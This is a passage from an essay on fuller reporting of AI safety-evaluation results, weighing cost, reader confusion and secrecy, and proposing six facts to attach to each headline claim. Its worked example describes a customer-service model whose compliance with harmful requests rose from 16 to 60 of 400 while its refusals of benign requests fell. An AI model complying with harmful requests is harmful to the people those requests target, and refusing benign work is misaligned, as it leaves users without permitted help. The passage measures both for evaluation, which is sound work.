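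### What fuller reporting costs

Some of these items are expensive. Developers will not train a frontier model six times for a report, and running long agent tasks is expensive even for outside testers. But the cost depends on the claim. A company needs control runs to claim that a certain dataset made its model safer, but not to claim only that its new model complies with fewer harmful requests than the old one. Control runs may be affordable if the company can show the effect in a small model with a method such as LoRA.

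Most of the remaining items take almost no extra work, because a company that has calculated a rate and a margin already has the counts and knows which answers it excluded and where its prompts came from. Human labels are the main exception, but collecting a few hundred takes little effort compared with the rest of the work on a frontier model.

A stronger objection is that fuller reports confuse readers. People do misread odds ratios, and when a page gives one change on four scales, they may be tempted to pick the most impressive. Reports can address this by putting the counts and the difference in percentage points in the main text, and the log-odds and log-ratios in an appendix for specialists. The objection about length is weaker, because the Sonnet 5 card already runs to about 145 pages and one extra line for each headline claim would add perhaps a page.

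Secrecy is a better reason for leaving things out. Anthropic instructed the model that reviewed the alignment chapter that it did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information or methods of misuse, among other things. Publishing a set of dangerous prompts would also let developers train on them, which would ruin the test. A company can avoid both problems by keeping the prompts private and describing how it chose them, or by showing them only to an outside evaluator. Publishing counts and denominator rules rarely reveals anything sensitive.

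A minimum version would attach six facts to each headline claim:

1. the counts for both models, with the total
2. any answers left out of the total
3. the difference in points, with its interval
4. whether both models faced the same prompts, settings and judge
5. how the evaluator chose the prompts, including whose failures influenced the choice
6. the result on matching benign prompts.

For the customer-service model, the note would read, "The model complied with 60 of 400 harmful requests, up from 16 (+11 points, 95% interval 7.5 to 14.5). We excluded no answers and tested both models on the same day with the same settings and judge. We wrote the prompts before testing either model. Refusals of benign requests fell from 32 to 12 of 400." A reader can check the arithmetic, restate the change on any scale and see that refusals fell on both kinds of request. The note leaves out the training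 data because, without the control runs, the company could not tell whether the agreeable replies caused the change.
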